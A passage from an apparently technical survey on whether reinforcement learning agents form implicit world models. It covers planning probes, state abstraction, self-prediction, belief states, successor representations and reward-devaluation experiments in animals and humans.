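The evidence that the agent plans is stronger. It uses the effects of moves to form candidate routes, drops those that hit obstacles, and picks one of the rest. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. The later study did find competing routes, which removes much of that doubt.

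The comparison is crude, though. Each step reduces the reward, so a textbook planner would add up the penalties along each route. The DRC does not seem to represent these penalties in its routes at all. It usually prefers the shorter route because a shorter route connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

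It is also unclear how far the result generalises. The DRC's grid-shaped memory applies the same weights everywhere, which suits a game whose rules are local and the same on every square, although Guez and colleagues presented it as a general-purpose network. A similar network without the grid solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, and in Sokoban a box can get stuck permanently.

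### Maps without sight

Navigation provides a second case. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents by reinforcement learning to reach a point at a given distance and direction inside a building. The agents could sense only their own movement, and nothing in the network's design encouraged mapping. They still reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never visited. They followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts, drawing on memories of about 1,000 steps.

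The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories. A map describes the state of the world, but here it also contains most of the transition function, because a step moves the agent forward unless a wall is in the way. Given that rule, knowing where the walls are is enough to predict the result of any step. The maps were selective, as the agents tended to forget exploratory detours. This is what one would expect if training preserves only what helps them reach the goal.

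Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for implicit planning in model-free agents that forage for food and avoid predators, a more open-ended task. They report planning-like behaviour in agents without an explicit world model. This extends the evidence beyond puzzles and single destinations, but behaviour is less direct evidence of planning than a mechanism found in the weights.

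### A robot policy that learned by copying

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, claim to have found a world model in OpenVLA, a network with 7 billion parameters that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The network was trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. The researchers count this as a special case of reinforcement learning and describe the training as "policy-based reinforcement learning". But the network never learned from rewards or from the results of its own actions, so the finding provides little evidence about what trial and error produces.

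The study is still useful as a test of the method. OpenVLA turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained probes to predict how the embedding would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Across four sets of tasks, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variation one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead. The one-step figures are lower because a single step changes the image so little that noise dominates. Probes that received only the current embedding did worse in every case.

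This shows that the network's activations contain information about the future, but not necessarily about the effects of actions. Suppose the network is about to move the arm left. Its activations will encode that decision, and a probe can learn that the arm will soon appear further left in the image. The probe would then have learned the action's effect itself, using only the action from the network. A better baseline would give the probe the chosen action and the instruction along with the current embedding. The researchers also made no interventions, so they can't say whether the network uses the information the probes found.

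### How much does the probe contribute?

OpenVLA illustrates the concern, which Richens and colleagues raised, that a probe may itself supply the knowledge it appears to find.

Keeping the probe small and comparing it with one trained on the raw input both help answer the objection. As a further control, Li and colleagues suggest training the same probe on a network with random weights, which also turns its input into a long list of numbers but hasn't learned anything. If the probe does equally well there, its success is due to the input and the probe itself. The best answer is to avoid using a probe, as the study of the path channels did. Its results also suggest that the earlier Sokoban probes had picked up some channels that merely correlated with the plan, which would explain why interventions with them worked less well.

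Even a perfect probe for the state doesn't test whether a network has learned the dynamics. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show this with CartPole, a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. A probe could still read the state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell.

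The researchers also tested agents with explicit models, including DreamerV3, on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 and one other agent earned high rewards even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the agents learned from images of CartPole, the predictions diverged from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. They suggest that the policy may contain information that compensates for the model's errors. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss an implicit model for being inaccurate, since explicit models can be inaccurate too.

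### Language-model agents

Language models learn to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so finding a world model in an agent built from a language model is not evidence that model-free learning created it. In the ECHO experiments, for example, reinforcement learning alone barely changed how well agents predicted a terminal's output.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated pretraining from reinforcement learning by pretraining language models on artificial crafting tasks, in which a model combines items according to recipes. Later reinforcement learning improved planning only within a certain range of task lengths and data quality, and was either unnecessary or ineffective outside it. What the model learned in pretraining therefore limited how much reinforcement learning could improve its planning.

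Most of the argument about these models is about whether their knowledge is coherent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes weak and strong senses of "world model". A network has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can decode the state from it. In the strong sense, the model must also be consistent as a whole, affect what the network does, and work in new situations. On this account, language models mostly have world models only in the weak sense.

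The best-known evidence of incoherence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. The street map reconstructed from the routes they produced contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much more accurate. The transformers' directions also got much worse when the researchers forced the taxi away from its destination three quarters of the time.

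*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes the conclusion that the network has no good map. Bad directions could come from a bad map, or from a good map and a faulty mechanism for locating the taxi on it or choosing the next turn. Experiments that altered the network's internal map found that the network uses it to navigate. Both findings can be true, and the directions are unreliable either way. Together, the findings show that a model reconstructed from behaviour can be worse than the one inside the network. The same risk arises when an observer extracts a transition function from an agent's policy.

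Good predictions can also come from shortcuts. To test for this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeatedly trained a network on small new datasets and examined how it extrapolated from them. A network that has learned Newton's laws from planetary orbits should extrapolate in ways that fit those laws. Networks trained on orbits predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to related tasks. The researchers concluded that these networks had learned heuristics specific to the original task.

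The training data seem to make a large difference. A transformer trained on random Othello games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them. Strong players avoid most possible positions, so a network that only has to predict their moves can do well without learning how the rules apply in the positions they avoid. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learning agent that soon settles on a narrow routine would gain little from learning what happens outside it.

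It may also be unrealistic to expect a general-purpose system to have a coherent world model. Li and colleagues speculate that one can hope to find, at most, a set of local world models, each of which works only for certain inputs. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, likewise describe the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented, though they argue this without experiments.

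An agent can compensate by keeping its model outside the network, for example as a map, a file of notes or a program that simulates the environment. People can inspect such a model, and it belongs to the whole system instead of the network alone. Writing things down also helped in Men and colleagues' crafting tasks, where models that spelled out how each action would change the state did better on long tasks than models that went straight to the next action.

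## What must the agent's representation of the state distinguish?

If two camera images differ only in a painting on the wall, an agent can usually act the same way in both cases, so it doesn't have to treat them as different situations. A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one because they are alike in some chosen respect. The choice of rule matters for world models because an agent can't predict a difference that its representation of the state leaves out.

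### Five rules for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier researchers' rules for merging states into five types. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, and each type allows every merger that the types above it allow.

| Rule | Two states may merge if they have the same |
|---|---|
| Model | expected reward for each action, and probability of reaching each group of merged states |
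| All Q-values | Q-values under every policy |
| Optimal Q-values | optimal Q-value for each action |
| Best action and value | best action, with the same value |
| Best action | best action |

Suppose rooms B and C still give a reward of 4 each, but the episode now continues. The only door in B leads to a garden, and the only door in C leads to a cellar. In either place the agent can rest for a reward of 3, or dig for a reward of 0 in the garden and 1 in the cellar. The episode then ends.

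An agent that acts well will rest, so both doors have an optimal Q-value of 3. A Q-learner can therefore treat B and C as one room without acting any worse. A model that predicts what comes next must distinguish them, because they lead to places with different rewards for digging. The rule about all Q-values also distinguishes them, since a policy that always digs gets 0 after B and 1 after C.

Even the model rule depends on the rewards. If digging gave a reward of 0 in the cellar too, the agent could merge the garden with the cellar and then B with C, although the doors would still lead to different places. A world model in the sense of an accurate P(s′|s,a) must keep each pair separate whatever the rewards are.

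The looser rules can fail even if the task never changes. Suppose there is also an attic, where resting gives a reward of 5 and digging gives 1, and a landing with one door to the garden and one to the attic. Resting is best in both places, so the loosest rule lets the agent merge them. Both doors then lead to the same merged state and look equally good, although the attic gives more reward. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with any of the other four rules still finds a best policy, while planning with the loosest can fail. Q-learning also reaches a best policy under those four, although under "best action and value" its estimates may never settle if the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

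So even a planner can merge B and C if it only has to do this one task. Its model would contain a single room whose door leads sometimes to the garden and sometimes to the cellar. This model is wrong about both rooms, but the best plan still has a value of 3, as in other cases of value equivalence.

Merging the rooms becomes a problem when the task changes. If the reward for digging in the cellar becomes 10, C is worth more than B. An agent with an accurate model can change that one reward and recalculate. An agent that has merged the rooms gives them the same value, whatever it learns about the cellar, until it learns to tell them apart again.

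Walsh and colleagues tried to choose abstractions that would survive such changes. Their method solves several tasks from the same family, finds which features of the state matter in any of them, and ignores the rest in new tasks. In their grid-world example, the state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that the agent should never take. Preserving the optimal Q-values requires X, Y and the colour, preserving the best action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. An agent that kept only X planned badly in new tasks, while the other two abstractions were safe. The guarantee assumes that the agent has seen enough tasks of the same kind, so it would not help with a reward for digging that no earlier task had resembled.

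### Why model-free agents learn to predict themselves

A Q-network can represent B and C differently, but its training doesn't require it to. Researchers nevertheless often train model-free agents to predict their own next internal state as an extra task. One reason is that observations are more plentiful than rewards, and another is that an abstract prediction can leave out irrelevant detail. LeCun gave both as reasons for learned models. A third reason is that Q-learning's targets keep changing because they depend on its current estimates.

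Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, show that many such methods aim at the same property. Let φ be the encoder, the part of the network that turns a state s into an internal state z = φ(s). The encoder is self-predictive if there are functions R̂ and P̂ such that, for every state and action,

expected reward = R̂(φ(s), a)

P(z′|s,a) = P̂(z′|φ(s), a)

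where z′ is the next internal state. In words, once the agent has its internal state and its action, the full state would not improve its predictions of the reward or of its next internal state. This is the model rule from the table, applied to the network's own representation.

In the example, the encoder must separate the garden from the cellar because digging gives a different reward in each. It must also separate B from C, because if it merged them, the agent could not predict whether the internal state for the garden or the one for the cellar would come next. A self-predictive encoder therefore keeps a distinction, between B and C, that the optimal Q-values don't require.

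Ni and colleagues also prove that an agent with correct optimal Q-values and predictable internal states does not need a separate reward predictor, because the Bellman equation then determines the reward. For the door in B, with γ = 1, the reward is 3 − 3 = 0, which is right because walking through the door gives no reward.

As with DreamerV3, training could make the encoder collapse and represent every state the same way. Self-predictive methods usually guard against this with a stop-gradient, which lets training adjust the prediction to fit the next internal state but not the reverse. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse when the encoder and the predictor are linear. In their experiments with larger networks, removing the stop-gradient made the internal states vary in far fewer independent ways, and performance fell.

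They then compared agents that differed only in what they learned to predict. On three of four simulated robots, self-prediction, in which an agent predicts its own internal states, greatly improved a standard model-free algorithm. On those three it also matched or beat a more elaborate method that added a reward model and planned three steps ahead. The elaborate method did better on the fourth robot, a humanoid. When the researchers appended as many as 256 random numbers to the robots' observations, performance fell faster for agents that predicted the observations than for self-predicting agents. But in 20 small grid worlds with clean observations, a limited view and a reward only for success, predicting observations worked best, and both kinds of prediction beat having none.

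Self-prediction can still fall short of a world model when outcomes are random. Many of these methods minimise the squared error, which trains the network to predict the average of the possible next internal states. If a door leads to the garden half the time and the cellar half the time, the network predicts an average of the two states, and the odds cannot always be recovered from that average.

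### MR.Q: learning from a model without planning

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea further in an agent called MR.Q, whose representation learns only from prediction. It works as follows:

- One encoder turns the observation into a list of 512 numbers, and another combines that list with an action.
- A linear layer uses the result to predict the next observation's list, the reward and whether the episode ends.
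- Separate networks for the Q-values and the policy take the encoders' outputs as their inputs, but their errors do not change the encoders.

During training, MR.Q's predictor runs forward five steps using actions the agent actually took, and the encoders learn from its errors. MR.Q never trains its Q-values or policy on predicted trajectories, and the agent doesn't look ahead when it acts. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore call MR.Q model-free, while acknowledging that it blurs the boundary with model-based methods.

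Their theory explains why predictive features might suit Q-values. Suppose the Q-value is a weighted sum of the features. One could learn the weights by a model-free update, or one could fit linear predictors of the reward and the next features and add up the predicted rewards. Both methods arrive at the same weights, and the error in the resulting Q-values is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · (reward error + w · feature error)

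where the two errors are the largest that the predictors make and w is the largest weight. So if a simple predictor does well with the features, a simple value function will too. MR.Q departs from this theory in several ways, including a non-linear value function. When the researchers restored the theoretical version, the score on walking and running tasks fell to about that of random actions. The theory is better seen as the source of the idea than as an explanation of why MR.Q works.

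MR.Q used the same settings on all 118 tasks it was tested on. TD-MPC2, in the table below, is a model-based agent that plans a short way ahead. The last column gives the best of the other model-free agents tested on each benchmark.

| Average score | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | Other model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 walking and running tasks (1 = an older model-free agent, TD3) | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.57 |
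| 28 control tasks, physical measurements (maximum 1,000) | 835 | 530 | 783 | 566 |
| The same 28 tasks, images | 602 | 463 | 492 | 510 |
| 57 Atari games (1 = human) | 2.54 | 3.74 | – | 1.08 |

DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari, with about 40 times as many parameters. Prediction clearly contributed to MR.Q's results. When its encoders learned from the Q-values instead of from prediction, the score fell by 0.56 on the first benchmark, 190 points on the second and 70 on the third. On one task, making a simulated dog walk, the score fell from 916 to 102.

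Fujimoto and colleagues suggest the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that plan. The results support this for standard benchmarks, but the comparison with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because those agents differ from MR.Q in many other ways. Testing MR.Q with and without planning would isolate it better. The researchers accept planning may matter more in harder problems, and MuZero's gains from longer searches in Go suggest it does. MR.Q also struggles where rewards are very hard to find. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 50, compared with 1,310 for DreamerV3 and 4,753 for a human.

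### When the agent can't see the full state

A single image of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. MR.Q therefore takes the last three or four images together. Speed is still harder to represent than position. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed three agents with explicit models, position errors were mostly 0% to 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocity errors were 3% to 22% of the control's, and were much larger for agents that learned from images than for agents that received the velocities directly.

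Under partial observability, an agent has to act on a memory of its history, because a few recent images don't help if the important event happened ten minutes ago. It therefore matters which histories that memory can treat as the same. Remembering the whole history is always enough. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, compare this solution to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything.

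A more economical solution is a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of the history. Suppose the agent is in one of two equally likely buildings. Left leads to room A with probability 0.8 in building 1 and 0.2 in building 2, and otherwise to room B. After each trip the agent returns to the start. If it goes left once and reaches A, the probability that it is in building 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it reaches A a second time, the probability rises to

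0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

One visit to each room, in either order, brings it back to 0.5, so the agent can merge those two histories without losing anything relevant.

A predictive state representation does the same job without referring to hidden states. It describes a history by the probabilities of passing tests, where a test is a sequence of actions together with observations that might follow. One test is "go left and see A". After two visits to A, the probability of passing it is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. After two visits to B, it is about 0.24. With enough tests, these probabilities contain everything the agent needs to know about its history to act well.

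### What betting reveals about memory

Classical results show that an agent can act optimally by using belief states, but not that it has to use them. Nayebi looks for conditions under which something like a belief state is necessary. The agent bets on whether a test will succeed, the environment carries out the test's actions, and the agent wins if it was right. As in the theorem for fully visible environments, a low average failure rate means that the agent seldom bets on the less likely outcome when the odds are clear. For example, if tests with a success probability of at most 25% or at least 75% make up half of all the bets, and the average failure rate is 2%, the agent makes this mistake on at most 6% of those tests.

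This limits what the agent can forget. Suppose its memory is the same after two visits to A as after two visits to B, and it has to bet on "go left and see A". It must then bet "yes" with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the visits to A and q after the visits to B, so it wins half its bets on average. An agent that remembered the visits would win 76% of them, so the first agent's failure rate is about 35%.

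Nayebi's general result concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. If a memory fails to distinguish histories that call for opposite bets, each with at least 75% confidence, the average failure rate is at least a third of the proportion of cases in which this happens. For example, if it happens in 30% of cases, the average failure rate is at least 10%. The result does not require the memory to distinguish histories that call for the same bet, such as one visit to A and two visits to A.

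For the same reason, these bets don't in general reveal the full predictive state. Suppose a sealed box contains a red or a blue ball, the agent's history makes red 70% likely, and nothing else remains to be observed. Every test then has a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. The best answer to every bet would be the same if red were 90% likely instead. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the probabilities undetermined in this way. Looking at the ball again only shows the same colour, whereas each pull on the stiff door was a new trial and so gave new information.

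Changing the stakes solves the problem. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the observer offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that thinks the test has a probability of 0.68 will prefer the test to the first seven, so the observer estimates 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average squared error is at most

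2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, this allows a typical error of 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for an agent that fails 1% of the time. Offering an agent threshold bets, like Wentworth's bets on rain at any odds, is close to asking it for the probability directly.

A predictive state describes what the agent expects at one moment. To predict further, an observer also needs to know how those expectations change after each action and observation. Nayebi shows that the observer can recover this from threshold bets too, if the changes follow linear rules and the observer can test enough different histories.

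### A fork with hidden controls

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ordinary rewards instead of bets. The agent sees the state and its goal, but not which of several environments it is in. If two of these environments require different actions at a state that every near-optimal policy passes through, an agent that is close enough to optimal in both must reach that state with a different memory in each.

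The proof limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. Say it reaches the shared state at step t with probability at least ρ, and a wrong action there costs at least Δ. If its expected return is within ε of the best possible, its chance of choosing wrongly is at most

η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · Δ)

If the memories had the same distribution in both environments, the agent would choose each action equally often in both, so it could not choose correctly in both. With ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.95, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, η is about 0.105. If the two environments are equally likely, the memories must then differ enough for an observer to correctly guess the environment from the memory at least 89% of the time.

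The researchers tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for every step.

| Agent | Success rate |
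|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
| Recurrent memory of states | 75% |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but sees whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

Guessing at the fork would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because training pushed it towards opposite actions in the same situation, and it often failed to settle on an action before time ran out. Probes showed what the agents with memory had remembered. On the first visit to the fork, no probe could detect whether the controls were swapped. When the agents returned after trying an arm, probes were right at least 97% of the time for those with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the one without.

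This illustrates the theorem well but, strictly speaking, does not test it. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which takes the correct arm immediately. On its first visit to the fork, an agent has not yet seen the evidence it would need to remember, so no agent can come close enough to that standard for the theorem to apply.

A second theorem shows that an observer can decode the local dynamics from the agent's memory if that memory is good enough to predict the optimal Q-values of many additional goals that depend on the next state. This is a much stronger requirement than choosing well at the fork. In ForkWorld, a decoder used the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only states. It mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. With the agent that had no memory, the decoder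 was no better than guessing.

However, the decoder had trained on the true next positions. It made no errors with the agent that could see whether the controls were swapped, although that input is a single bit. The decoder had learned the layout of the fork from its own training and needed only that bit from the agent.

An agent can therefore need memory without needing a full model. Once it has tried the controls in ForkWorld, it only has to remember whether they are swapped. At the fork, it can look up the right button in a table with four entries, one for each combination of goal and controls. The table doesn't predict where any button leads. A model also can't replace the memory, because an agent could know the exact transition function for both sets of controls and still fail half the time if it forgot which set it had.

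## What happens when the rewards change and the world does not?

Suppose room A in the two-room building stops giving a reward of 10 and gives nothing, while room B still gives 4. The doors work as before, so left leads to A with probability 0.8 and right leads there with probability 0.2. An agent whose model keeps these probabilities separate from the rewards can change one number and recalculate:

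Q(left) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

Q(right) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

It goes right on its next trip. It has to find out about the change first, but one visit to A is enough.

A Q-learner stores only the totals, 8.8 and 5.2. Each total combines the rewards of both rooms with the chances of reaching them, so the table has no separate entry for the reward in A. If the agent were told that A is now worthless, it could not use the information because it has nowhere to store it.

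### How a Q-learner catches up

With a learning rate of 0.1, a trip left that ends in A lowers the estimate from 8.8 to 7.92. On average, each trip left closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its new correct value of 0.8, so after n trips the estimate averages

0.8 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

After six trips left, the agent's estimate for left is about 5.05. This is below its estimate of 5.2 for right, so it tries going right. But the estimate for right is also out of date, and it now falls towards 3.2. It soon drops below the estimate for left, and the agent goes left again. The agent switches back and forth until the estimate for left is below 3.2, which takes about twelve trips left in all. Each of those trips earns 2.4 less on average than a trip right would have.

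Relearning takes longer when the reward is many steps away. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which introduced P-learning, gives the example of a maze with no randomness and a reward only at the goal. The best value of a square d steps from the goal is γᵈ, so the values depend only on the distance to that goal. If the goal moves, the values are wrong almost everywhere.

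An explicit model doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. MuZero's model might hold only the 8.8 for "left", and would then be as hard to correct as the Q-table. The advantage comes from keeping the rooms distinct and the rewards separate. Agents such as Dreamer, which act from a stored policy, also need to practise inside the model with the new rewards before their behaviour changes, though they can do this without any more real trips.

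### Storing visits instead of values

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a representation that falls between a Q-table and a model. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. Let M(s,a,s′) be the expected number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, with later visits discounted:

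M(s,a,s′) = Pr(s₁ = s′) + γ · Pr(s₂ = s′) + γ² · Pr(s₃ = s′) + …

Here s₁ is the next state, s₂ the one after it, and so on. If R(s′) is the reward for entering s′, then

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ M(s,a,s′) · R(s′)

This is the usual return with its terms grouped by state rather than by time step. It multiplies the total visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up the results.

In the two-room building, the entries for "left" are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. When A's reward falls to 0, the agent multiplies the same entries by the new rewards and gets a value of 0.8 for "left". The entries for "right" give 3.2, so the agent switches to "right" at once, without simulating anything.

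The agent can learn the table in much the same way as a Q-learner learns values. After moving from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j:

M(s,a,j) ← M(s,a,j) + α · [ 1(s′ = j) + γ · M(s′,a′,j) − M(s,a,j) ]

The term 1(s′ = j) is 1 if the agent has just entered j and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy takes next. This is an ordinary value update for a task that pays 1 for entering j, so the whole table amounts to Q-values for many tasks at once. (It follows, as in P-learning, that an observer could work back from a complete table to the transition function.)

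Dayan's main concern was generalisation. If two states lead to similar futures, what an agent learns about the value of one should usually apply to the other, and the successor representation encodes such states similarly.

### Where the stored visits go wrong

Now suppose the rooms give no reward, but A has a door to a vault, which gives a reward of 10, and B has a door to a closet, which gives 4. With γ = 1, going left is still worth 8.8. Somebody then places the agent in A and B several times, but never at the start, so that it can discover one of two changes. Either the vault and the closet have swapped rewards, or A now leads to the closet and B to the vault. In both cases, going right is now worth 8.8 and going left only 5.2.

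| What the agent stores | First move after the rewards swap | First move after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | Right | Left |
| Transition function and rewards | Right | Right |

The Q-learner corrects its values for A and B, but its values at the start stay the same because it has made no new trip from there. A replay buffer could pass the new values back, although its older transitions would still describe the old building. The agent with the successor representation handles the new rewards by computing 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. After the doors swap, its entries for "left" still predict the vault with probability 0.8, and it has to go left several more times to correct them. An agent with a transition function changes the two entries for the doors and recalculates its values.

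The successor representation can also fail when only the rewards change, because the visits it stores depend on the policy the agent was following. Suppose the original building has a corridor before the choice between left and right, where the agent can walk on or leave by a side exit with a reward of 2. The agent learned its table while always going left after the corridor, so its entries for "walk on" are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the reward at A then drops to zero, these entries give walking on a value of 0.8, and the agent takes the exit. Walking on and going right would have earned it 3.2 on average.

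### Successor features and forward-backward methods

One remedy is to store a table for each of several policies. A table for "walk on, then go right" would have given the correct value of 3.2. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this generalized policy improvement. For each action, the agent looks up the value under every stored policy and uses the highest. If the tables are accurate, the agent does at least as well on the new task as the best of the stored policies.

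Successor features replace the expected number of visits to each state with an expected total for each feature, such as coins collected or collisions suffered. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the Q-value is the same weighted sum of their expected totals, and a new task only requires new weights. The method clearly beat the alternatives in navigation tasks and on a simulated robot arm. It can't express a reward for something that none of the features measures.

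Forward-backward methods learn the features and a whole family of policies together. A list of numbers, z, identifies each policy. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, two networks, F and B, learn to satisfy

F(s,a,z) · B(s′) ≈ M(s,a,s′) / ρ(s′)

where M is the successor table for policy z and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in a reference set of states. When a new reward function r arrives, the agent sets z to the average of r(s′) · B(s′) over that set. Substituting into the formula for Q-values gives

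Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ M(s,a,s′) · r(s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · z

so the agent takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z, without any further training or experience.

The hard part is learning F, because F defines the policy for each z and also has to predict what that policy will do. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) tries to avoid this circular dependency with a simpler method. The networks also can't represent every reward function accurately because their size is limited. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) therefore adds a search for a better z once the reward is known.

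Even so, the approach works on real hardware. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used a single forward-backward model to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. When the researchers specified a reward for a certain walking speed, wrist height or pelvis height, the robot walked, moved its arms or crouched accordingly, without retraining. The demonstrations covered selected tasks, all involving how the robot moves its own body. A newer method, *ABI* (2026), learns one such representation from recorded behaviour and uses it to guide other policies without changing them.

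### Devaluing a reward in rats

Psychologists used changes in reward to study animals before most of these algorithms existed. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A control group learned to dislike the free food in the same way. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. In both of their experiments, rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

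Withholding the food during the test was essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The control group had an aversion of similar strength, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. A stored value for pressing would therefore have stayed high, so the rats that pressed less must have remembered something about which food the lever produced.

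Rats may have to learn a food's new value by tasting it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately afterwards, half the rats received an injection that put them off the sugar water. The other half received it six hours later, too late to have that effect. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Those that tasted it again performed the first action less than those that did not.

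For the first action, the rats' behaviour looks like that of an agent that stores rewards separately, because they updated the value of the sugar water in one situation and applied it in another. The second action changed without the extra taste, which Balleine and colleagues attribute to a simpler process in which cues close to the food influence behaviour directly. A devaluation effect is therefore weaker evidence of planning when the action comes just before the reward.

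### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests the same distinction on every trial. A person chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. The person then chooses between two options on that screen and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

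The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose symbol 1 usually leads to a green screen and symbol 2 to a blue one, and both screens are worth 0.5. The person picks symbol 1, lands on blue and wins, which raises the value of blue to 0.6. Someone using a model would calculate

symbol 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

symbol 2: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switch to symbol 2. A simple model-free learner would raise the value of symbol 1, because choosing it led to a win, and would be more likely to choose it again.

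Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. The balance varies between studies. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), the model-based weight averaged 63%.

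Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region linked to learning from reward, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although they had expected it to follow only the model-free ones. The model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against the idea of a separate model-free learner in that region.

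### Habits that look like plans

A person can solve the two-step task without predicting anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that treats the end of the last trial as part of its current state. It learns ordinary model-free values for its next choice in each of four situations:

- After a win on green, choose symbol 1.
- After a win on blue, choose symbol 2.
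- After a loss on green, choose symbol 2.
- After a loss on blue, choose symbol 1.

If this agent chooses symbol 1, lands on blue and wins, it chooses symbol 2 next, as a planner would, but it only looks up the answer in a table. A second simulated agent kept a running estimate of which screen was currently better and had a fixed choice for each possibility. It behaved very similarly to a planner and earned about as much.

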